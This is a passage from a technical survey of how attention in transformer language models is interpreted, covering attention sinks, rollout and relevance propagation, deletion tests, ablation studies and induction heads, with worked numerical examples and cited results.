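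Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how a few coordinates of a token's vector become huge in Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of the input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. In one or two early MLPs, a few output coordinates have an enormous multiplier, and they all respond to nearly the same input direction. When a token's vector points in that direction, these coordinates become huge together. Later layers add comparatively tiny amounts, so the coordinates stay huge until an MLP or attention layer near the end cancels them by adding values of opposite sign.

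The first token nearly always produces massive activations. Causal masking lets it attend only to itself, so each of its attention weights is 1 and the attention layer applies the same linear function to it in every text. That function turns almost any token's vector towards the trigger direction. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues examined, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, but the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Periods and newlines can also produce them, because many early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself, which has a similar effect.

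Normalisation then makes these tokens' vectors nearly identical. Llama rescales each vector so that its squared coordinates average 1. For example, the hidden vectors (3000, 1, −2, 0.5) and (3000, −1, 4, 2) become approximately (2, 0.001, −0.001, 0.000) and (2, −0.001, 0.003, 0.001), which removes almost all of the difference between them. The tokens' keys are therefore almost identical in every text, so a head can learn queries that reliably match them. Sun and colleagues found that, in heads with sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens.

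The head computes its values from the same rescaled vectors, so a sink's transformed value must also be nearly the same in every text. Even if that value is not a short vector, the head adds something close to a constant, which carries almost no information about the text's content.

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time to find out which parts of the design cause sinks. They measured sinks with the "sink ratio" from Gu and others, which is higher when sinks are more common. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

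| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention layer and MLP | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate that depends on the hidden vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate that does not depend on the input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
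| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 coordinates instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Extra normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on later positions made the activations ten times larger and greatly reduced the sinks. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, but a model can produce one without them.

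Experiments with gates are the best evidence that sinks let a head switch itself off. A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers computed from the current hidden vector, so it can remove the head's contribution whatever the attention weights are. When Sun and colleagues added such a gate, the sinks almost disappeared. A gate with fixed values, which cannot switch a head off for one token and on for the next, had little effect. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* had already reported that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with the first kind of gate had no attention sink.

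All the ungated models in the table use softmax, but two of them have few sinks, so softmax alone is not enough to produce sinks. Sun and colleagues argue that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction, which is common in short contexts. This would explain why training only on later positions reduces sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger claim, with evidence from what it calls trigger-conditional tasks. The results for models trained only on later positions suggest that whether sinks are necessary depends on the task.

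A large weight on the first token is best read as a sign that the head is mostly idle at the current position. Deleting this sink from an attention map and rescaling the other weights can be worse than leaving it in. If a head's weights are 0.95 on the sink and 0.03 and 0.02 on two words, rescaling turns the last two into 0.6 and 0.4, which makes an idle head look as if it is choosing between the two words.

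### Positions that hold several words

Even when a position contributes a lot, the contribution may not come from the word displayed there, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues estimated the extent of this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), using 408 examples averaging 58 tokens.

They used gradients to measure how strongly the hidden vector at one position responds to a small change in each input embedding. Dividing each response by the sum of all the responses gives each input token's share. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. A position's own token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

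A hidden vector can still identify its original word when most of its content comes from elsewhere. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear function to map hidden vectors from the last layer back to input embeddings, then looked for the nearest embedding in the same text. They recovered the right token 93% of the time, though the task was easier because there were only a few dozen tokens to choose from.

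An attention map labelled with words correctly shows which positions a head attends to, but the labels often misidentify the information it retrieves from them. If a head in layer 10 attends to "visualization", it may be retrieving something that an earlier head copied there from "data". Brunner and colleagues found that mixing between tokens is mostly local, so the true source will often be close to the highlighted word. Nearest neighbours contribute most at every depth, although distant tokens contribute more in later layers than in earlier ones. These estimates of each token's contribution are approximate because they use gradients, which measure the response to very small changes rather than the effect of removing a word.

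### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights. Suppose the transformed values of three tokens are 1, 2 and 3 times the same vector. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the head outputs 2 times that vector. It gives the same output with weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, or 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The middle token's share of the attention can therefore change from 2% to 98% without affecting anything later in the network.

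The same thing happens in real heads when the text is long enough. Let *n* be the number of tokens, stack their transformed values as the rows of a matrix T, and write the weights at one position as a row vector **a**, so that the head's output is **a**T. Each value has only d_v coordinates before W_O widens it (64 in the original transformer and in BERT), so T has at most d_v linearly independent rows. If *n* is larger than d_v, there are at least *n* − d_v independent row vectors **z** for which **z**T = 0. Together with their combinations, they make up the null space of T. Adding any of them to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

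(**a** + **z**)T = **a**T + **z**T = **a**T

The new weights must also add up to 1, so the entries of **z** must add up to 0. This condition leaves at least *n* − d_v − 1 independent directions. The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so we can always add a small enough multiple of **z**. If nearly all the attention is on one token, that multiple may have to be very small.

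A BERT head reading 128 tokens has at least 63 directions in which its attention weights could move without changing its output. A head with 128 coordinates reading 4,096 tokens has at least 3,967 such directions. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights that barely changed a classifier's prediction, whereas moving the weights in these directions leaves the head's whole output exactly the same.

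Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that lies in the null space, and called what remains "effective attention". In BERT, this made no difference for texts of up to 64 tokens, but as texts grew longer than that, effective attention resembled the original weights less. The large peak at separators in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the result Kobayashi and colleagues obtained by a different method.

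But effective attention removes the ambiguity by discarding information about where the head actually attended. In the three-token case above, its values are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43 for all three sets of weights, including the set in which the head puts 98% of its attention on the middle token. The values can also be negative and need not add up to 1.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the null-space argument covers only how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them. If queries and keys have d_k coordinates, the matrix of scores for a whole text has rank at most d_k. The logarithms of a set of alternative weights are the scores that would produce them, up to a constant for each row, and these scores may form a matrix of much higher rank. In that case, no queries and keys with d_k coordinates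 could have produced the alternative weights.

A test of this used film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and generated 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights for each review, all with exactly the same output as the original weights. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because each required scores with a rank above 64, the head's maximum.

Counting equations and unknowns suggests why the restriction is so tight. If the keys stay fixed, the attention weights at a given position can change only if the query changes, and the query has 64 coordinates. Keeping the output the same means satisfying 64 equations, one for each coordinate of the value. Because there are as many equations as unknowns, a small change to the query will normally change the output.

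The reply rests on the same requirement as Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace, that alternative weights should be ones the model could produce. This requirement leaves fewer alternatives but does not rule them all out. Random alternatives are unlikely to have low rank, but a search for low-rank ones might succeed, particularly if the keys can change too. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the weights are still prone to being non-unique and that smaller keys make them "more identifiable".

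They also proposed two design changes. The first is to shrink the keys, which did not reduce accuracy in their one-layer classifiers. On film reviews, accuracy was 88.4% with one-coordinate keys and 80.3% with the usual 64 coordinates. The second is to give each head 512-coordinate values and add the heads' outputs, which left no null space for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. We can conclude little about large language models from either result. When Sun and colleagues reduced heads from 128 coordinates to 8, shrinking keys and values together, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3.

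### Words that count against the output

A token's contribution to a logit can be negative, even though its attention weight never is. If B's transformed value in the three-token example were (−2, 0) instead of (2, 0), B would lower the candidate word's logit by 0.489, but its attention weight would still be 0.245. If the model still predicted that word, someone looking at the attention map would wrongly count B among the reasons.

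Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the highest-scoring word or image region has the opposite effect to the one its score indicates. They removed that word or region and ran the model again. If the score is positive, the model's confidence in its original answer should fall. If confidence rises instead, the explanation has the wrong sign, which they call a faithfulness violation. They removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, and replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results.

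The table gives the share of violations for attention weights alone and for three combinations of those weights with the gradient of the model's answer with respect to each weight.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

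Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation must distinguish support from opposition. Adding only the sign of the gradient reduces violations considerably, but adding only its size, which leaves every score positive, reduces them at least as much on all three datasets. Much of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a different word as most important, though the full reduction requires both the sign and the size.

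Weighting attention by vector length still does not show whether a word counts for or against the model's answer, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. On questions about images, this method and plain attention each had violation rates of about 40% in two of the models. In one Yelp review that the model classified as negative, both methods marked "good service" as well as "horrible garbage" as support for that answer.

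Liu and colleagues used recurrent and convolutional networks to classify text and tested transformers only on questions about images, so their figures are not estimates for language models. The figures do suggest that the problem gets worse with depth, because violations increased for almost every method as the researchers added layers to the text classifiers. Odd inputs can distort the results of any deletion test, including this one, but using three methods of removal reduces the risk.

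### What a calculation can correct

Multiplying the weight by the gradient works well because the gradient measures how much the logit changes with the weight, which the weight alone does not show. In the three-token example, the candidate's logit changes at rates of 0.1, 2 and 0 with the weights of A, B and C. Multiplying these rates by the weights gives 0.067, 0.489 and 0, which are exactly the three contributions. In general, position *j* contributes aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O **w** to a word's logit through one head, where **w** is the word's column of W_U. Every factor is available from a single run of the model. This product accounts for short vectors, sinks whose values have little effect, and words that lower the output's logit. However, it covers only the head's direct effect and treats the final normalisation as fixed.

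Mixing is harder to correct for. The contribution above belongs to a position, and assigning it to words requires tracing information back through every earlier layer, including MLPs, whose output is not a simple sum over their inputs. Brunner and colleagues approximate this with gradients. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, is a cruder approximation.

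If the transformed values allow several sets of attention weights to give the same output, no calculation can make the weights unique. This doesn't matter for some purposes, because the weights the head used are recorded and don't have to be inferred from its output. But the recorded weights don't show that the output would have been different if the head had attended elsewhere. To claim that, a researcher has to change the attention and run the model again.

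## Combining attention across layers to score input words

From the second layer onwards, an attention map links positions whose vectors already mix information from several words. To give each input word a single score, a method therefore has to trace that word's information through all the layers to the position where the model makes its prediction. Simple methods use only attention weights, and later ones also include other parts of the network.

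### Rollout and flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods that need only the attention weights. Both average the heads of each layer into a single matrix A, in which row *i* holds the attention weights at position *i*. To account for the residual stream, they then replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. This assumes that half of a position's content after the layer comes from attention and half was already there.

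Attention rollout treats each entry of the new matrix as the share of information that passes between two positions. Multiplying the entries along a path gives the share that travels by that path, and adding the shares for all paths between two positions gives the total. Multiplying the layers' matrices together computes these totals.

Take a decoder-only model with two layers and a text of two tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. Suppose the second token's row is (0.4, 0.6) in the first layer and (0.7, 0.3) in the second. Averaging each with the identity's second row, (0, 1), gives (0.2, 0.8) and (0.35, 0.65). The second token's rollout is then

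0.35 × (1, 0) + 0.65 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.52)

The last layer's map alone puts 70% of the attention on the first token, but rollout puts slightly more than half on the second token.

Attention flow treats the same entries as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow between the final position and each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first token can receive 0.35 directly and 0.2 through the second token's position, for a total of 0.55. The second token can receive 0.65. These totals add up to more than 1 because the method computes the flow for each input token separately. Flow is much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

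To test both methods, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets …". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and ranked the words by this change. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with this ranking was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

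That comparison makes the new methods look slightly better than they are, because raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69. Most of what rollout recovered was therefore already visible in the first map, before any mixing. The result also did not transfer well to a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify film reviews, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

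Neither model used causal masking. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder both methods will favour early tokens, and recommend first correcting for how much of the text each position can attend to. This happens because any share that reaches the first token stays there. In the two-token example, ten layers like the second layer would leave the second token with 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%, of its own rollout. Attention sinks make this worse, because rollout counts the weight on the first token as information taken from it.

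Even without masking, rollout can give nearly the same scores for every position, so the scores provide little information about what any one position used. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between two rows of a matrix. It is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are the same, so a value close to 0 means that the scores barely differ between positions. In the example it is 0.8 for the first layer and 0.52 for the two layers together. In transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, it fell as the researchers included more layers. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention spreads, not as a faithful attribution.

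### Weighting attention by its effect on the answer

Rollout ignores the value and output matrices, normalisation and the MLPs. It also produces the same map for an input whichever output the researcher wants to explain, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) made this criticism in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and added that rollout doesn't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

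Their simplest remedy is in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, where Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average the rest over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The score matrix R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it to R + ĀR. A head with no effect on the chosen answer adds nothing to R, whereas rollout weights all heads equally.

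Because the negative products are set to zero, a word that counts against the answer gets too little credit rather than credit with the wrong sign. The scores therefore don't show what nearly changed the model's answer. The gradients account for later MLPs and normalisation, but the step from one layer to the next still follows attention alone.

### Propagating relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works from the output to the input. It first divides the chosen logit among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each of those amounts among the inputs of the layer before. Its guiding principle, conservation, requires the scores at every stage to add up to the same total.

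In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 2, they receive 3 and −1. When contributions nearly cancel, the scores can become very large. Contributions of 3 and −2.99 give an output of 0.01, so an output relevance of 1 would give the inputs 300 and −299. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) includes among the standard rules the ε-rule, which prevents this by adding a small number to the output before dividing by it.

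In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) analyzed the other parts of a transformer, starting with Gradient × Input. This method multiplies each input by the gradient of the logit, and in a linear layer it gives the same result as the LRP rule. They showed that it breaks conservation in two places.

Normalisation is one step where this method loses relevance. Doubling a centred vector hardly changes its normalised version, so the gradient along the vector's own direction, which this method measures, is almost zero. If the vector's variance is 1 and the small constant in the denominator is 10⁻⁵, about 0.001% of the relevance gets through. Ali and colleagues' LN-rule treats the standard deviation as a fixed number, which makes normalisation linear and preserves the total relevance.

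The other is the attention head, where a hidden vector affects the output through both its value and the attention weights. Gradient × Input counts both effects, and their sum generally differs from the relevance the head received. The AH-rule treats the attention weights as constants, so the head becomes a weighted sum and each position receives what it contributed to that sum. For the earlier three-token head, this gives the same contributions as the calculation by hand. Both rules need only a few code changes, which stop gradients from passing through the attention weights and the standard deviation.

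The drawback of the AH-rule is that it assigns no relevance to queries or keys. Suppose the word "not" affects a prediction only by making a later head attend to a different word. The AH-rule credits the word that the head attended to and gives "not" no credit for redirecting it. In terms of the two circuits, the rule explains what the OV circuit copied but treats the QK circuit's output as given.

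AttnLRP, which Achtibat and others published in 2024, restores this part. It splits the relevance of a head's output equally between the values and the attention weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the scores. A position with score *s*, weight *a* and relevance *r* on its weight receives *s*(*r* − *a* × the sum of all the *r*). In the three-token head, A's score receives −0.303 and B's 0.177. The signs make sense, because raising A's score would take weight away from B, which contributes much more. The sizes are harder to interpret, because adding 1 to all three scores would change A's relevance to −0.455 and B's to 0.353 without changing the attention weights or the output.

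According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers did not redistribute relevance through MLPs. Later versions use an identity rule, which passes relevance through the nonlinear function unchanged. Many current models also multiply the outputs of two parts of an MLP, and Gradient × Input counts this product twice. If the outputs are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but Gradient × Input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. *RelP* (2025) lists the half-rule for this case, which assigns 3 to each.

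Every new type of layer may need another such rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by attaching rules to elementary operations instead of whole layers. The software records these operations when it runs a model.

### Testing scores by deletion

Researchers usually compare these methods by removing parts of the input in order of their scores. If the scores are right, the model's accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant parts are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the most relevant parts first. This produces the same series of partial inputs as removing the least relevant parts first, but in reverse order, so the two tests measure the same thing if they use the same blank to replace missing parts.

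Chefer and colleagues ran both deletion tests on ViT, a transformer that classifies images by treating small patches as tokens. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in 50,000 photographs and computed the area under the accuracy curve as a percentage. The table combines the results of their two papers.

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
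|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| LRP with older rules | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Last-layer attention, heads weighted by LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| LRP relevance × gradient (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention × gradient (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The two tests rank the methods differently. Rollout is better than LRP-weighted attention on one and worse on the other, and the last two methods also swap places. The gap between rollout and the best method is about 3 points on the first test and 1.5 on the second. LRP did worst on the first test, but this version of LRP predates the rules for attention and normalisation.

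Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method scored 18.01 and 52.43 when it used only the layer closest to the output, about 1 and 2 points worse than with all the layers. Most of its improvement over raw attention therefore came from gradients and relevance rather than from combining layers.

Results also depend on the model. Chefer and colleagues used the scores to outline objects found by DETR, an object detector in which one set of tokens attends to another. Average precision was 0.1 for rollout, 5.6 for raw attention and 13.1 for attention × gradient. Rollout was not designed for attention between two sets of tokens, so they had to extend it, which may explain part of its low score. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested transformers that read gene activity instead of words. On its measure of faithfulness, where higher is better, rollout scored 0.017, −0.002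 and 0.885 in three comparisons, and LRP with the AH-rule scored 1.198, 1.085 and 4.948.

Deleting part of an input may change the output just because the damaged input is odd, and a model may keep its answer if the same evidence remains elsewhere. These tests can show that one method is much worse than another, but they can't distinguish methods that differ by half a point.

### Learning scores from attention patterns

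For these reasons, Mihaila (2026) argues in *Learning to Explain* that agreement with human judgement is the more principled test. Mihaila's ExpNet is a small network that learns which attention patterns indicate that a word is important. For each token, it reads 24 numbers from BERT's last layer, which measure how much each of the 12 heads attends from the classification token to that token and back. People marked the words that justify the label in the training examples for one of the three tasks, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them for the other two.

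Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third by comparing the words it marked with those marked by people. Its F1 score was 0.398 on film reviews, 0.468 on ungrammatical sentences and 0.473 on hate speech. The best of 13 other methods scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396. The comparison favours ExpNet because the other methods were not trained on human choices and had to mark a fixed number of words per text, while ExpNet could vary the number.

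Even if ExpNet outperformed other methods in a fair comparison, that would show only that its explanations are plausible. BERT might classify a post as hate speech because of a username, and ExpNet could still highlight the insult because it has learned which words people mark. Faithfulness is difficult to test, but that doesn't justify measuring plausibility instead.

### Attention inside an established framework

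*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) builds attention into the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the average rise in the payoff when that player joins a group, across all the groups it could join. With words as players and the model's output as the payoff, an exact calculation for 20 words would take about a million runs of the model.

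Eggen and colleagues replace the model's output with a payoff that takes little computation. They multiply attention weights by their gradients, drop negative gradients, and average over all heads and layers. In their first version, the payoff of a group of words is the sum of the resulting numbers from the classification token to each word in the group. Because the payoff is a simple sum, each word's Shapley value is its own term, so this version just returns the gradient-weighted attention. The guarantees of Shapley values apply to the substitute payoff, and Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe the model only as well as the substitute does.

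### Following credit through the keys

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, try to include the QK circuit without gradients or changes to the model. Their method, UNPACK, relies on a hidden vector being the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. With the query held fixed, an attention score is therefore also a sum, with one term per component. MLPs can be split in a similar way, because the input to each unit is the same kind of sum.

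UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the chosen logit. For an attention head, it divides that contribution among the positions the head read from, then divides each position's share among the components that made its key match the query. It repeats this until it has assigned all the contributions to the input embeddings. The resulting scores can be negative. The method also lists the paths it followed from the logit to the inputs.

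Chen and colleagues tested the method on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Alice". In the smallest GPT-2, "Alice" received the most credit in 97 of 100 prompts. Because this could simply reflect copying, they also compared the two occurrences of "Bob". The first kept strong credit but the second lost it, which did not happen in control prompts with three different names. The same pattern appeared in five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models.

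That result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, whose mechanism researchers already knew. The basic version also uses the transformed values only in its first step. Further back, it divides a head's credit among positions by attention weight alone, so the problem of large weights on short vectors returns in long chains. Chen and colleagues compare variants that use the values throughout.

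### Detecting errors without explaining them

Attention weights can be useful for detecting errors even if they don't explain what a model does. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang et al., 2024) uses them to detect statements in a model's output, such as a summary, that the source text does not support. For each head and each new token, it computes a lookback ratio, which compares the average attention weight on prompt tokens with the average weight on tokens the model has already written. The reasoning, as *LEMON* (2026) explains it, is that a token is more likely to be unsupported if the model attended mainly to its own earlier output.

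Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.4 on 20 tokens of the model's answer. The average weights per token are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.02), or 0.23. A simple classifier, trained on about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, uses the ratios from all the heads to estimate whether the prompt supports the text. *Lookback Lens* also uses the classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations, which helps only if at least one is correct.

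The classifier can work as long as the ratio correlates reliably with errors, even if a low ratio is a symptom of the error rather than its cause. For example, if the model lacks the relevant fact, the prompt may contain nothing worth attending to. A high ratio may not measure use of the source either, because the first token of the prompt is usually an attention sink and an idle head can produce a high ratio. A user can reasonably treat a warning from the detector as a reason to check a sentence, but not as an explanation of why the model wrote it.

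### When there is no full map

All these methods need the attention weights, and the software that runs large models often doesn't keep them. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a single head has about 5 billion weights that causal masking doesn't set to zero, which take up 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fused kernels, which combine the steps of attention into one operation, compute the weights in small blocks, use them and discard them. Recomputing a few rows of weights from the queries and keys takes little compute, but rollout needs every row in every layer, so in practice it requires a slower implementation and shorter texts.

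Other designs, such as sparse attention, never compute a full map, because each position computes weights for only some of the earlier ones. Rollout can treat the missing weights as zeros, but the map doesn't show why the model skipped those positions. Some image models also lack full maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied rollout to ViT but not to Swin-Tiny, which attends within small windows and merges patches as it goes, so its layers have no maps of matching size to multiply.

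Linear attention drops the softmax and keeps a running summary of the text in a matrix of fixed size. One can compute how much each earlier token contributes to the result, but in many versions these numbers can be negative and need not add up to 1, so rollout cannot multiply them as shares. Hybrid models alternate linear layers with ordinary attention, and a rollout over the ordinary layers alone would leave out any information the linear layers moved between positions. Relevance propagation can still pass through the linear layers if someone has written a rule for each operation they use.

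## Finding out what attention heads do by changing them

Rollout, relevance propagation and similar methods score input words using values from an unaltered run of the model. To learn what a head contributes, researchers usually look at its attention pattern, guess what it does, and alter the head to see whether the output changes as they expected.

### From a pattern to a hypothesis

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a simple grammar classifier. For every word in a set of newspaper sentences, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with human grammatical annotations. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Another head linked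 articles and similar words to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed-distance rule.

These are the best cases, and for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head beat the fixed rule by only 0.2 points. No head did well at grammar overall. The best one found the right word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

An accuracy of 86.8% is too high to be luck, but it measures only where the head attends. The head might copy the verb's meaning, its tense, or something that later layers never use. Other heads might supply the same information. One test is to interfere with the head and check whether BERT gets worse at something that depends on direct objects.

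### Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching

In the three-token example, the head adds (0.556, 0.090) to the residual stream, which raises the candidate word's logit by 0.556. Zero ablation replaces this output with (0, 0) and runs the rest of the model as usual. If this is the last layer and we ignore normalisation, the logit falls by 0.556. The comparison shows how the model performs without the head, but later layers may never normally receive a zero output from it. If they depend on the head's usual output as a constant, removing it can disrupt them even when the head carries no information about this text.

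Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. If that average is (0.5, 0.05), the logit falls by only 0.056, because the head's output is nearly the same across those texts. Mean ablation removes only the part of the output that varies from text to text, so its result depends on which reference texts the researcher chose.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on a second text, store the head's output, and insert it into the run on the first text. If the head outputs (−0.1, 0.3) on the second text, the logit falls by 0.656. When the texts differ in only one respect, such as a name, the change in the logit shows whether the head carries information about that difference. When the second text is unrelated, researchers call the method resample ablation. Single replacements give noisy results, so they average over many.

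A researcher who patches in only one direction can also miss a head that matters. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Replacing one head's output with its output from a misleading text changes nothing, because the other head still works. But inserting one head's correct output into a run on the misleading text restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, replacing either one's output breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

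### How many heads a model needs

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) zero-ablated heads in an English-to-French transformer and in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a single head from the translation model's encoder changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those the score rose.

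Michel and colleagues also kept just one head in a layer and removed the rest. In BERT, this made no significant difference in any layer. In the translation model, one head was enough in most layers, but doing this to the last layer that attends from the decoder to the encoder lowered the BLEU score of 36.05 by 13.56 points. They then removed heads from the whole network, starting with those to which the model's error was least sensitive. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply, so although most heads can be removed individually, they can't all be removed together.

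Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further by letting the model adapt as it lost heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, added a penalty for every gate that stayed open, and continued training. An English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU points after they removed 38 of its 48 encoder heads. A model trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 points after they removed 44 of 48.

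Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified heads that attend to a neighbouring word, heads that follow a grammatical relation, and a head in the first layer that attends to the rarest words in a sentence. Pruning removed these specialised heads last. Kadem and Zheng's 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describes the neighbouring-word heads as among the least important in this study, but Voita and colleagues reported the opposite.

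Because training continued during pruning, the result shows how few heads are enough after the model adapts, not how many the original model used. Some of the remaining heads took over functions from those removed. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well. Small models did worse when trained from scratch than when pruned from a larger model, with one configuration scoring 28.95 rather than 29.36. Extra heads may therefore help a model learn even if it can later do without them.

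### Induction heads

Pruning ranks heads by importance but does not explain how they work. The best-understood case is a pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text about the Dursley family contains "Durs" followed by "leys", and "Durs" has just occurred again. At the first "leys", an early head attends to the previous token and records that it was "Durs". At the second "Durs", a head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "leys" and raises its logit. This later head, called an induction head, completes "A B … A" with B for any A and B, including sequences that never occurred in training.

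Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and must raise that token's logit. The researchers then asked whether these heads account for in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in average loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

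In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same period. The new ability also made some predictions worse, such as that of the first "Mrs Potter" after two instances of "Mrs Dursley".

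Induction heads and in-context learning could emerge together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't normally form induction heads, because it has no earlier layer to record the previous token. They let each key mix in the previous token's key, which supplies that information. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. This is good evidence that access to the previous token is the bottleneck, though the change could help other mechanisms too.

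They also removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In models with MLPs, ablations are harder to interpret because a head may matter through its interaction with an MLP. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. The evidence for those models is the same jump during training and a few examples from a model with 13 billion parameters, including an induction head that attends to the matching word in a translated sentence. The claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models is therefore well supported, but the claim that they account for most of it is not, because other mechanisms that need two layers may form at the same time.

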